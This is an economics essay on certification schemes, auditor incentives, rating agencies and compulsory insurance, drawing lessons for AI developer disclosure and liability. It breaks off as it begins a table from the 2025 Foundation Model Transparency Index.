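TRUSTe was the best-known seller of website privacy seals in the 2000s. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year and displayed the seal where visitors entered their details. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without a seal among about half a million of the most visited sites, using ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's computers entered a new email address in every sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed every program the sites offered to check for spyware.

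| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy sites among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with the seal may have more forms and downloads, which give them more ways to fail, but they were still more likely to be untrustworthy when Edelman compared only sites with these features.

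The seal was a very weak sign, though, and a well-informed visitor would have ignored it. Because so few sites had the seal, it explained less than 0.01% of the variance in trustworthiness. Even if half of all sites had carried it, with the same failure rates, it would have explained about 0.6%.

TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. It revoked two certifications in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

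Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor did not test for compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe itself would err toward calling them trustworthy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had named was never certified and was on the member list by mistake. Only 50 certified sites failed, so a few such mistakes would affect the failure rate. But even if ten of the 50 had been listed by mistake, the rate would be 4.4%, still well above 2.5%.

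The seal's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that less respectable sites then paid for the seal to benefit from that reputation. This trend is less certain than the main result, because he had to assume that sites had not changed since they joined.

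BBBOnLine, the rival seal, came from the Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints. Sites had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and comply with about three dozen rules. Three of the 287 sites with the seal failed, compared with about seven expected if they were as likely to fail as other sites. In that case, three or fewer failures would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The careful checks slowed the scheme, which had issued only 631 seals when Edelman wrote and later closed to new applicants.

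BBBOnLine charged the sites it certified almost as much as TRUSTe did, so the source of their money cannot explain the difference between them. Both had a bad incentive. Edelman (2006) pointed out in an earlier post that such certifiers are paid for each certificate they issue and get nothing for rejecting an applicant.

### Responsible Care and the companies that were already members

The American chemical industry had a worse reputation to repair. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry rather than individual companies. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

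The program directed companies to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, with no requirement for outside verification. The association could expel a company but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. Since 1987, American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government. The study used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants up to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

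Members were more likely than non-members to work in polluting branches, and they also polluted more than similar companies in the same branch. The second difference, which reflects on how well a company is run, was small. By the study's correlations, membership explained about 7% of the variance in how polluting a company's line of business was, but only 0.6% of the variance in how much a company polluted relative to others in its line of business.

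Adverse selection does not explain this well, because most of these companies had not chosen Responsible Care. They already belonged to the association, which dates from 1872, and the program came with membership. King and Lenox found that dirty companies did not rush to join afterwards, nor did clean ones leave in large numbers. So a seal can be a bad sign even if no firm joins to hide a poor record. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or does not trust, so the existence of a code is already some evidence about the risk.

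### Did members clean up?

From 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' emissions fell only about 2 points faster. The association could still have presented the period as a success, because pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half.

When King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, they found no statistically significant effect of membership. But only a few dozen companies joined or left, so this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier by comparison.

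Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To account for differences between members and non-members, they looked for reasons a company might join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, Dow Chemical might join because regulators were pressing its plant in New Jersey. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change its emissions in Louisiana, so if those emissions change after Dow joins, the program is the likely cause.

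By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

The size of the effect is doubtful. An earlier version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most of its calculations and an increase of 7% to 9% in a few. The method would also give a wrong result if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving polluting work to Louisiana, because it would attribute the added pollution there to Responsible Care. It is safer to conclude that the program did not reduce emissions than that it increased them.

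King and Lenox suggest why membership might do harm. Without a common program, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A shared code makes companies look alike, so in the terms used here, the common pool helped to create a pooling equilibrium. After an accident, a company can also cite the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

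The record on accidents is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found substantially fewer accidents at participating plants. An explosion destroys the company's own property and makes the news, whereas routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors. Companies therefore have their own reasons to follow good advice about preventing explosions, and a program without penalties may be enough to spread it. For AI, this suggests that developers would willingly share ways to prevent failures that embarrass them, and that voluntary schemes will do less about harms that nobody traces back to a developer.

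### What outside certification added

From 2005, the association required members to get a certificate from an independent auditing firm and renew it every three years. Many of the program's critics had asked for this fix.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare program members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change to third-party certification. On average, certification had no detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

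The likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals but did not hold it to any level of emissions, as a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explains. A heavily polluting plant could therefore pass if it kept good records. The draft also reports that by 2002 laws covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification had less to add.

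Certificates for management systems are sometimes useful. The same draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for such systems, cut pollution more than other plants did. But an AI developer could also get a certificate for having a risk process, and the certificate would provide little information about the risk itself.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

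Even an auditor who measures the right thing may report it falsely. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

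They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half at random. The other half went on hiring auditors as before. For the chosen plants, four things changed over the two years of the trial:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
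- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but re-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors had therefore caught at most one violator in eight. Many of their reported readings bunched just below the limit, which honest measurements would not do.

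Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The difference also appeared within firms that worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it accurately when they were rewarded for doing so.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a typical plant from the 50th to the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. This is better evidence than anything from Responsible Care because the plants under the new rules were chosen at random. It is also rare in showing that both honesty and the outcome improved.

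No group of plants in the trial got central payment alone, so the trial cannot show that firms should not pay their own auditors. People often cite it as proof of that claim, which may still be true. The re-checks might have been enough by themselves, since an auditor who expects a second measurement has reason to be honest whoever pays. Random assignment also meant that a plant could not drop an auditor for bad news, and the fixed fee was high enough to pay for proper measurements, which the market price often was not. The accuracy bonus started later than the rest, but its effect is hard to isolate because the auditors by then also had a year's experience of re-checks. A government that copied only the central fund would be trying something that nobody has tested.

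Gujarat also had advantages that a new scheme might lack. Plants could not opt out, and the regulator could punish those that broke the limit. Honest reports would have changed much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

### Bond issuers and their ratings

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but now borrowers mostly do. The two largest agencies began charging borrowers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, which created a natural experiment. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the grades that both agencies gave to the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower grades on average while only Moody's charged borrowers, and the gap closed after Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

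So the source of payment seems to affect the grade. This does not show which grades were more accurate, since Standard & Poor's could have been too harsh before. But its grades rose mainly for bonds where it had the most to gain from a higher grade, such as those from borrowers likely to pay large fees.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found signs that sellers of the complex securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008 had shopped for lenient rating agencies. Securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if their sellers had picked the most lenient agency.

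*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that among top-rated securities backed by pools of debt, those with grades from both large agencies defaulted more often than those with only one. If shopping were the whole problem, a second top grade should have meant fewer defaults. The paper argues that the agencies were catering to their customers, with each loosening its judgment when the other was more lenient.

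Shopping and catering need different remedies. Requiring firms to publish every grade they ask for would stop shopping, because they could no longer hide the bad ones, but it would not stop catering, which happens before any grade exists. Assigning an agency to each firm, as in Gujarat, would reduce both. Publishing every outside evaluation that an AI developer commissions would help only if the evaluators were not already competing to please developers.

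More competition among credit rating agencies may make their ratings less reliable. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that when Fitch grew large enough to compete with the two older agencies, their ratings rose and predicted default less well.

### Trading cards and seller badges

Some certificates that sellers pay for do inform buyers. A sports card's value depends heavily on its condition, but novices struggle to see small flaws. Grading companies inspect the card, give it a numerical grade and seal it in plastic. *That's News to Me!* (Jin, Kato and List, 2006) used field experiments to test who learned from these grades. The first company's grades gave inexperienced traders new information but added little to what dealers could already see. Later companies used finer scales to set themselves apart, and market prices reflected the differences.

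Competition made card grades more precise and bond grades less reliable, although the seller paid for the grade in both cases. The reason may be that experts can check a card grade quickly. A dealer can tell within a minute whether the grader was generous, and a generous grader's cards will then sell for less. It takes years to learn whether a bond grade was generous, and the agency has already been paid by then.

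A much larger study, Kido and Ohtsubo's (2026) preprint *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms*, examines when sellers pay for grading. It collected 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards. Sellers had paid for an outside grade in 4% of them. In another 33%, they described the condition themselves, which is free and which nobody checks before the sale. The rest made no claim about condition.

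Sellers with strong reputations tended to rely on their own word, especially for cheap cards. Those with weaker reputations and expensive cards tended to pay a company for a grade. A good reputation raised the price of cards that the seller had graded. It did not raise the price of cards that a company had graded and seemed to lower it, which Kido and Ohtsubo cannot readily explain.

Their model shows why a seller's word can be worth something. Suppose 30% of cards are good, a good card is worth V and a bad one is worth nothing. The seller of a bad card can say nothing and get 0.3V. If the seller lies and buyers believe it, the price is V, but the buyer complains afterwards and the seller loses 0.5ρ in future business, where ρ is reputation on a scale from 0 to 1. Lying does not pay if:

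V − 0.5ρ < 0.3V, or V < 0.71ρ

Buyers can therefore trust a seller with a perfect reputation on cards worth up to 0.71, but a seller with a reputation of 0.2 only on cards worth up to 0.14. An outside grade costs 0.2 in the model. Sellers of good cards prefer it once the card is worth more than 0.71ρ + 0.29, where ρ is the seller's reputation. That threshold is 1.0 for the seller with a perfect reputation and 0.43 for the other. When a card's value is between the trust limit and the grading threshold, buyers only partly believe the seller's own claim.

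This depends on buyers finding out about lies. If they noticed only one lie in ten, the expected penalty would be 0.05ρ, and even a perfect reputation would back a claim only up to 0.07. Buyers of AI systems seldom find out whether a safety claim was true, and the stakes can be high. By this logic, a developer's reputation should do little to back its claims about severe risks, even if it works well for claims about everyday quality.

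The study has no data on the cards' true condition. The behavior of its sellers and buyers fits a market with reliable outside grades, but the model assumes that a bad card cannot get a good grade. That assumption would have been badly wrong for Gujarat's old auditors.

eBay also certifies sellers itself, with a badge for the top-rated ones. In 2016 it dropped most buyer reports from the criteria and put in direct measures of what sellers do, such as fast shipping. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, found that sellers then improved on the new measures. Buyer reports are closer to what buyers care about, but they also depend on luck and on how fussy the customers are, so a careful seller could miss the badge through no fault of its own. Under the new rules sellers knew exactly what to do, and some did just enough to reach the mark. Sales also shifted toward large sellers.

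An AI regulator would face the same choice between counting incidents, which depend partly on luck, and requiring particular precautions.

### What the better schemes had in common

| Scheme | What somebody checked | Who paid for the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mostly what the site said about itself | The site | Worse sites than average |
| BBBOnLine | Complaint record and site practices | The site | Better sites than average, possibly by chance |
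| Responsible Care before 2002 | Only what the company said about itself | Nobody outside | Dirtier members, no cut in emissions, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Management systems | The company | No detectable change |
| Gujarat, old rules | Emissions | The plant | Most violations hidden |
| Gujarat, new rules | Emissions, with re-checks | A central fund | Far fewer false reports, less pollution |
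| Sports-card grading | The card | The seller | Novices learned something new |
| eBay badge from 2016 | Mainly the seller's conduct | eBay | Sellers improved on what eBay measured |

Certifiers do not always need to be paid independently of those they certify. Sellers pay trading-card graders, for example, and the grades still inform buyers. Independent payment seems to matter most where nobody else can soon tell that the certifier was wrong, as with bond ratings and smokestack emissions. Severe AI risk is another such case.

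Certification schemes appear to need a substantive check before admitting a firm, which limits how many firms they can take. This was a serious problem for BBBOnLine, which had the whole internet to cover, but it should be a smaller one for AI, where a few companies build the most capable systems.

A scheme also needs a way to punish members that fall short. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programs and found that a credible threat of expulsion helped keep the worst polluters from joining. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a lecture summary from the Tuck School of Business, likewise lists impartial checks and the power to discipline members as features of effective programs.

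Expulsion is a weak threat in a small industry, because losing one of five large members defeats much of a scheme's purpose. The American nuclear industry avoided this problem. According to King and Lenox, a government regulator could act on the findings of the industry's self-regulatory institute, and it ordered a shutdown after one such report. The industry had few companies, as AI does, but regulation had limited competition among them. AI developers compete hard, so they have more to gain by cutting corners and probably need a stronger regulator to keep them honest.

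The re-checks used in Gujarat may be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second engineer could measure the same chimney and establish whether the first reading was right. Rerunning an AI safety test can show whether the first evaluator reported the result honestly, but if the test itself misses the danger, both evaluators will miss it.

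## Compulsory insurance and what it shows about pooling

Governments rarely make firms join certification schemes, but they often make people and firms buy insurance. The usual reason is adverse selection. In insurance, the buyers hold the hidden information, so the spiral pushes the price up. Risky customers make expensive claims, which raises the price and drives safer customers away. Economists can study this closely because insurers record who bought a policy, at what price, and how much each customer later cost.

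### How a mandate stops a spiral

In *Selection in Insurance Markets*, Einav and Finkelstein (2011) explain the problem with three curves. The demand curve shows how many customers would buy a policy at each price. The marginal-cost curve shows the expected claims of the last customer to join, and the average-cost curve shows the average expected claims of everyone who has joined so far. For most products, a firm's costs do not depend on who buys. In insurance, the hidden risk that makes people eager to buy also makes them expensive to cover, so all three curves slope downward.

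Suppose five customers have expected losses of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 a year, and each would pay up to 8 more than its expected loss to avoid the risk. Insurers cannot tell the customers apart, and they compete until the price equals the average cost of insuring their customers.

| Last customer to join | The most it would pay (demand) | Its own expected cost (marginal cost) | Average cost of everyone who has joined |
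|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 48 | 40 | 45 |
| 30 | 38 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 28 | 20 | 35 |
| 10 | 18 | 10 | 30 |

If insurers start with a price of 30, the average cost for all five, customers 10 and 20 refuse to buy. The other three cost 40 on average, so the price rises to 40 and customer 30 leaves. The price then rises to 45, which the last two are willing to pay, and the spiral stops. The three uninsured customers each value insurance at 8 more than it costs to provide, so the market loses 24 of a possible gain of 40.

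If the law makes all five buy, the price returns to 30 and the market recovers the 24. Some customers are still worse off, since customer 10 has to pay 30 for a policy it values at 18.

A mandate is not always useful. If each customer would pay 20 more than its expected loss instead of 8, all five would buy at 30 without a mandate. If each would pay only 8 more, but each policy cost 10 to sell and administer, a mandate would waste 2 per customer. Einav and Finkelstein conclude that once insurance has such costs, only data can show whether a mandate does more good than harm.

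Insurance markets can also have *advantageous selection*, in which cautious people buy more insurance and have fewer accidents. Einav and Finkelstein cite a study of long-term care insurance in which cautious people were more likely to buy a policy and less likely to enter a nursing home. This kind of selection and administrative costs together lead too many people to buy insurance, and a mandate would add to the excess. Tests for adverse selection in health, life, car and home insurance have had mixed results.

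### A spiral at Harvard

The clearest spiral on record happened at Harvard. The university offered its staff a generous health plan with a wide choice of doctors, and several cheaper plans, called health maintenance organizations (HMOs), that restricted that choice. Until 1994 it paid most of the extra cost of the generous plan. From 1995 it contributed the same amount whichever plan an employee chose. *Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) studies how this affected the roughly 10,000 full-time staff. About 3,000 of them belonged to unions that did not accept the change until 1996, so they served as a comparison group for the first year.

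The generous plan had cost a family about $500 a year more than an HMO, and the gap rose to about $1,000 in 1995. Membership fell by four percentage points among staff under the new rule and hardly changed among the others. The people who left were four years younger on average than those who stayed, and the plan lost money. Its insurer raised the premium by about 16% after inflation, which widened the gap for a family to about $2,000. More people left. According to the insurer's records, they had cost 20% less than the plan's average, while those who stayed had cost 11% more. By 1996 the plan's share of staff had dropped from about 20% to 8%. The plan lost money again, and Harvard and the insurer closed it in 1997.

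Cutler and Reber estimated the loss to society at 2% to 4% of what Harvard had spent on health insurance. But Harvard gained, because insurers competing under the new rule cut their premiums by 5% to 8%, mostly out of their profits.

The spiral destroyed the best plan even though almost all employees stayed insured, so a law requiring them to have *some* health insurance would not have saved it. A law that made AI developers buy insurance but let each choose its own policy could have the same weakness. The developers that thought themselves most at risk would choose the broadest cover, and its price could rise until insurers stopped offering it.

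### No market-wide spiral in New York

In April 1993 New York made insurers charge the same price for a given plan to everyone who bought it individually or through a small employer, whatever their age or health. Because nobody had to buy insurance, the rule seemed likely to cause a spiral of rising prices and falling enrollment. One insurer raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%. Enrollment fell, and the people who remained insured were older.

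Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared New York with Pennsylvania, which had no such reform, and Connecticut, which had a milder one. Coverage fell and the insured population aged in those states by almost the same amounts as in New York. They also compared workers at small firms with workers at large ones, which the law did not affect. For 1991 to 1996, their preferred period, the estimated effect on coverage was zero, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. When they started in 1987 instead, they estimated a fall of 1.6 points, which could be due to chance.

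The law did change what people bought. The share of insured small firms that offered an HMO rose by 25 percentage points in New York and hardly at all in the other two states. Healthier customers seem to have moved to cheaper plans instead of dropping their insurance, much as happened at Harvard.

*Is the ACA's Individual Mandate Helpful or Harmful?* gives figures that fit this pattern. In the health insurance exchanges of California and Washington, raising one plan's premium by $100 a year would cut demand for that plan by 20%, but raising every plan's premium by the same amount would cut total demand by only 2%. People are much more willing to switch plans than to go without insurance, so a spiral can close a plan long before it threatens the whole market.

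New York's result does not hold everywhere. Curto (2022) studied policies that supplement Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, by comparing people who lived within 25 miles of a border between states with different rules. Adverse selection was substantial where insurers had to accept every applicant at the same price. Healthy people in those states can wait to buy a policy until they get sick, and they still have Medicare in the meantime.

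### What mandates achieved

Massachusetts has required most of its residents to have health insurance since 2007. Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, found that premiums and average costs then fell significantly among people who bought their own policies, as expected if healthier customers had joined. They valued the reduction in adverse selection at $51.1 million a year, or 4.1% per person. This is the best evidence here that a mandate can reverse adverse selection, although the dollar figure depends on their model of the market. In an earlier version (2013), they estimated that the best penalty for staying uninsured would be $2,190, more than the state charged.

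The federal government introduced a similar penalty in 2014, and Congress cut it to zero from 2019. No spiral followed. Sign-ups through the exchanges fell from about 11.8 million for 2018 to 11.4 million for 2019, and the average premium of the plans used to set subsidies fell slightly. But this was a poor test of the penalty's effect. Insurers had already raised premiums sharply for 2018, partly because they doubted that the government would enforce the penalty. Most customers also received subsidies that limited their payments to a share of their income, so higher premiums could not easily drive them away. Einav and Finkelstein's curves show that a large enough subsidy can keep everyone insured without any penalty.

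The evidence from Texas is harder for supporters of mandates to explain. Workers' compensation insurance pays for injuries at work, and every other American state requires nearly all employers to buy it. Texas employers can decline, but their injured workers may then sue them. In 2014, about 20% of Texas workers lacked this cover, compared with 1.4% of workers in the rest of the country.

Cabral, Cui and Dworsky (2022), in *The Demand for Insurance and Rationale for a Mandate*, studied how coverage changed when Texas regulators revised the relative premiums for different kinds of work, as they regularly do, by 9.3% on average. When a premium rose by 1%, coverage fell by about 0.3%. If the employers that dropped coverage had been the safer ones, the average cost of insuring those that stayed would have risen, but the researchers found no sign of this. They also did not find that insurers'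 market power, or the costs that uninsured injuries impose on hospitals and health insurers, would justify a mandate. They allow that there could be other reasons for one, such as employers or workers underestimating the danger.

Compulsory insurance can correct adverse selection, but it is easy to exaggerate how often it is needed for that. A government that wants every AI developer to join a scheme should first find out which developers stay out of voluntary ones. If the careful developers already join, a mandate brings in the careless ones, which is useful for reasons other than correcting adverse selection. If both kinds stay out because joining is expensive, a subsidy might work as well as a penalty.

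### Everyone joins and nobody learns who is risky

These mandates changed who was in the pool and what the average member paid, but they did not reveal which members were risky. New York's pricing rule even stopped insurers from using information they already had, such as a customer's age.

A mandate can also remove information. In the five-customer example, only 40 and 50 buy insurance voluntarily. An outsider who understands the market can infer that an insured customer has an expected loss of 45 on average and an uninsured one 20, so insurance status explains 75% of the variance in risk. Once the law makes all five buy at 30, the outsider can no longer use insurance status to distinguish between customers, and informativeness falls to zero.

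Compulsory insurance is meant to share losses, and a uniform price does that without showing who is high-risk. Sick people often want a pool in which nobody can single them out. A disclosure scheme for AI, however, is meant to help outsiders tell developers apart. Insurance mandates are therefore evidence that a law can make developers take part, but not that outsiders would then learn more from their claims.

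The two aims can also conflict. Einav and Finkelstein give an example in which 10% of customers have an expected cost of 20, 60% a cost of 5 and 30% a cost of 4. The groups would pay at most 30, 20 and 7.5 respectively, so everybody buys at a single price of 6.2. Suppose that the middle group are all women, the other two are all men, and insurers may charge by sex. Women pay 5. The average man costs 8, which is more than the low-risk men would pay, so they leave and the price for the remaining men rises to 20.

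| Rule | Who has insurance | Price | Informativeness of sex, price and purchase together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price, sex not recorded | Everyone | 6.2 | 0% |
| Price by sex, voluntary | All the women and the high-risk men | 5 for women, 20 for men | 100% |
| Price by sex, compulsory | Everyone | 5 for women, 8 for men | 10% |

When insurance is voluntary and priced by sex, outsiders can work out everyone's risk, but 30% of people have lost their insurance. A mandate brings them back but again hides most of the difference in risk between the men. Insurance could cover everyone and still reveal everyone's risk only if insurers could measure each customer's risk well enough to charge for it.

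### When insurers do find out

Insurers often try to set premiums according to risk. In Texas, a roofer's employer pays a different rate from an accountant's, and insurers adjust an employer's premium for its past claims, a practice called *experience rating*. Such pricing may partly explain why Cabral and colleagues found no adverse selection, since an employer has less of an advantage over its insurer when the premium already reflects much of what the employer knows. They also cite a 1996 study by Butler, which found no systematic difference in workplace death rates between employers that took part in the system and those that stayed out. An outsider could therefore learn little about an employer's safety from whether it was insured, but might learn more from its premium.

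Claims are informative when accidents are frequent. Suppose that half of employers have 5 injuries a year on average and the other half have 10. If the number of injuries varies by chance in the usual way, one year's record explains about half of the variance in risk between employers. In the earlier example of severe AI accidents, it explained only about 1.4%. An insurer could therefore learn quickly from claims which AI system gives customers wrong refunds or leaks their data, but would learn very little about which one might help someone attack a power grid.

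For rare accidents, an insurer has to inspect the customer instead. It has better incentives than a certifier like TRUSTe, because it may have to pay for the accident if it approves a careless developer. It also has strong leverage, since it can refuse to sell a policy until the developer answers its questions. Some insurers now exclude AI harms altogether and so give up that leverage.

Even a well-informed insurer considers only the losses it would have to pay. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million. One developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $500 million, and another has a 1% chance of causing one that costs $50 billion. The insurer expects to pay $5 million a year for either, so both get the same premium, although the second developer's expected harm is 100 times as great. Harms that nobody can trace to a developer do not affect the premium.

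Insurers also tend to keep what they learn private. Neither the insurer nor the developer has much reason to publish an inspection report, which could help the insurer's competitors. If a law made every AI developer buy the same minimum cover from insurers free to set their own prices, and made the premiums public, outsiders could compare developers using prices set by companies with money at stake. They would have to adjust for each developer's size, since a company with ten times as many customers should expect more claims. The premiums would be most useful for assessing everyday harms and least useful for catastrophes.

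### The nuclear industry's shared bill

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the American nuclear power industry must pay for an accident, and in return requires operators to show that they can pay up to that limit. Each large plant must buy private insurance, which now covers $500 million. Since a 1975 amendment, the operators of all the country's large reactors have also had to share any damages above that amount, up to a cap that is now about $158 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. No accident has cost enough to require these shared payments. Insurers paid about $71 million after the worst accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

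The cap is the same for every reactor, however well its operator runs it. The shared layer therefore commits money to victims but does not measure any operator's safety or lower a careful operator's share.

Shared liability gave nuclear operators a reason to worry about one another, and they now inspect one another's plants through the industry's self-regulatory institute. But the dates suggest that shared liability was not the main cause of these inspections. Operators became liable for one another in 1975, at $5 million per reactor, but this alone did not produce systematic inspections. They founded the institute in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island had shown that one company's mistake could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Four years is a short time in which to judge the effect of shared liability, however, and the original $5 million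 was small for a utility.

The industry's mutual insurer, which the operators own, uses the institute's plant ratings when setting premiums for damage to members' own property. Insurance and inspection therefore support each other within the industry, as one would hope. But the institute does not publish the ratings, so a family living near a reactor cannot look up its rating.

### Would AI developers watch one another?

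*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Friedman models the idea on the funds American insurers use to cover a failed competitor's customers. A developer currently has no financial reason to care about damages beyond what it could pay, since victims bear them. If its rivals had to pay instead, they would have a reason to monitor it, press it to be careful and share tools that make AI systems safer.

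Whether developers would monitor each other depends partly on how much each would gain. Suppose there are five developers, each able to pay $60 billion, and one of them might cause $100 billion in damage. The other four would share the remaining $40 billion, at $10 billion each. If monitoring cut the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.9%, it would save each of them $10 million a year on average, or $40 million together. If it cost $25 million a year, it would be worthwhile for the four as a group, but each would prefer that somebody else did it. They would need to agree to split the cost, and Friedman expects them to do so, with third-party audits and an antitrust exemption if necessary. This seems feasible with only a handful of developers, though they compete much harder than electric utilities do.

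Rivals would also need to see the models they were monitoring, and a developer has good commercial reasons not to show them its unreleased ones. An independent auditor could inspect the models for them, but then most of the benefit would come from the audit, which a government could require without making anybody share liability.

Friedman wants riskier developers to pay a larger share, and suggests estimating risk from the computing power a developer uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure a developer's size. Two developers of equal size would owe the same share even if one took far more care, so the formula would not reward the careful one or help outsiders identify it. Friedman compares the formula to how the US government charges banks for deposit insurance. But bank supervisors can examine a bank's books, and nobody yet has comparable access to every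 AI developer.

A common objection to shared liability is that it encourages recklessness, because a developer can pass part of the bill to others. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible developer has exhausted its own means. This answers the objection, because the developer then loses everything it has with or without the scheme. For the same reason, the scheme gives the developer no new direct incentive to take care, so any improvement has to come from pressure from its rivals. Friedman also worries that bankrupting a developer might sometimes do more harm than good, and considers making the others pay sooner. The developer would then have less to lose, and pressure from its rivals would have to make up for that.

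Shared liability might even give developers a reason to keep one another's secrets. Before an accident, a developer that discovers a rival's carelessness gains if the rival fixes it, and can press for the fix privately. After an accident, evidence of carelessness could help victims win their case, and the developer that supplied it would have to pay part of the damages. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable. Developers who would share the damages might help keep such judgments rare by withholding evidence, unless the law made them hand over what they knew.

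The developers could also pay only a limited amount. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and the five developers in the example could together cover less than 2% of that. For accidents on that scale, sharing the bill leaves the public with nearly all of the cost and adds little to each developer's existing fear of ruin.

One part of the proposal could give outsiders information about developers' safety. Friedman suggests that developers might insure one another through a mutual company, as many large American law firms do, with basic cover for members that meet minimum safety standards and more cover for those that take further precautions. If the mutual inspected its members carefully and published each one's level of cover, customers could compare developers using the judgment of people who understood the technology and would lose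 money if they were wrong. The members would probably prefer to keep the levels private, as the nuclear industry does with its ratings, so the law creating the scheme would have to require publication.

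## What AI developers have disclosed when free to choose

Before 2025, AI developers in the United States and Europe could mostly decide for themselves what to publish about safety. Their disclosures were much patchier than the theory of unraveling predicts. According to that theory, nearly all of them should have published their results, and the few that did not should have been the least safe.

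### Thirteen developers scored for openness

The fullest record is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. (A foundation model is a large AI model that other products build on.) The index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, such as whether the developer has published the model's energy use, training data or risk test results. The developer earns one point for each sufficient public answer.

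For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two people score every answer separately, and the scorers agreed 89% of the time. Developers could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a developer put into answering.

The index measures openness, not safety. IBM earned a point for reporting that its model scored between 0.81 and 0.87 on tests for seven kinds of harm, and would have earned the same point if the scores had been half as high. Only ten of the 100 questions are about the model's risks and the safeguards built into it, although a few others, such as those on incident reporting, also bear on safety. The last column of the table shows the total points for those ten questions.

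| Developer | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Points for risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
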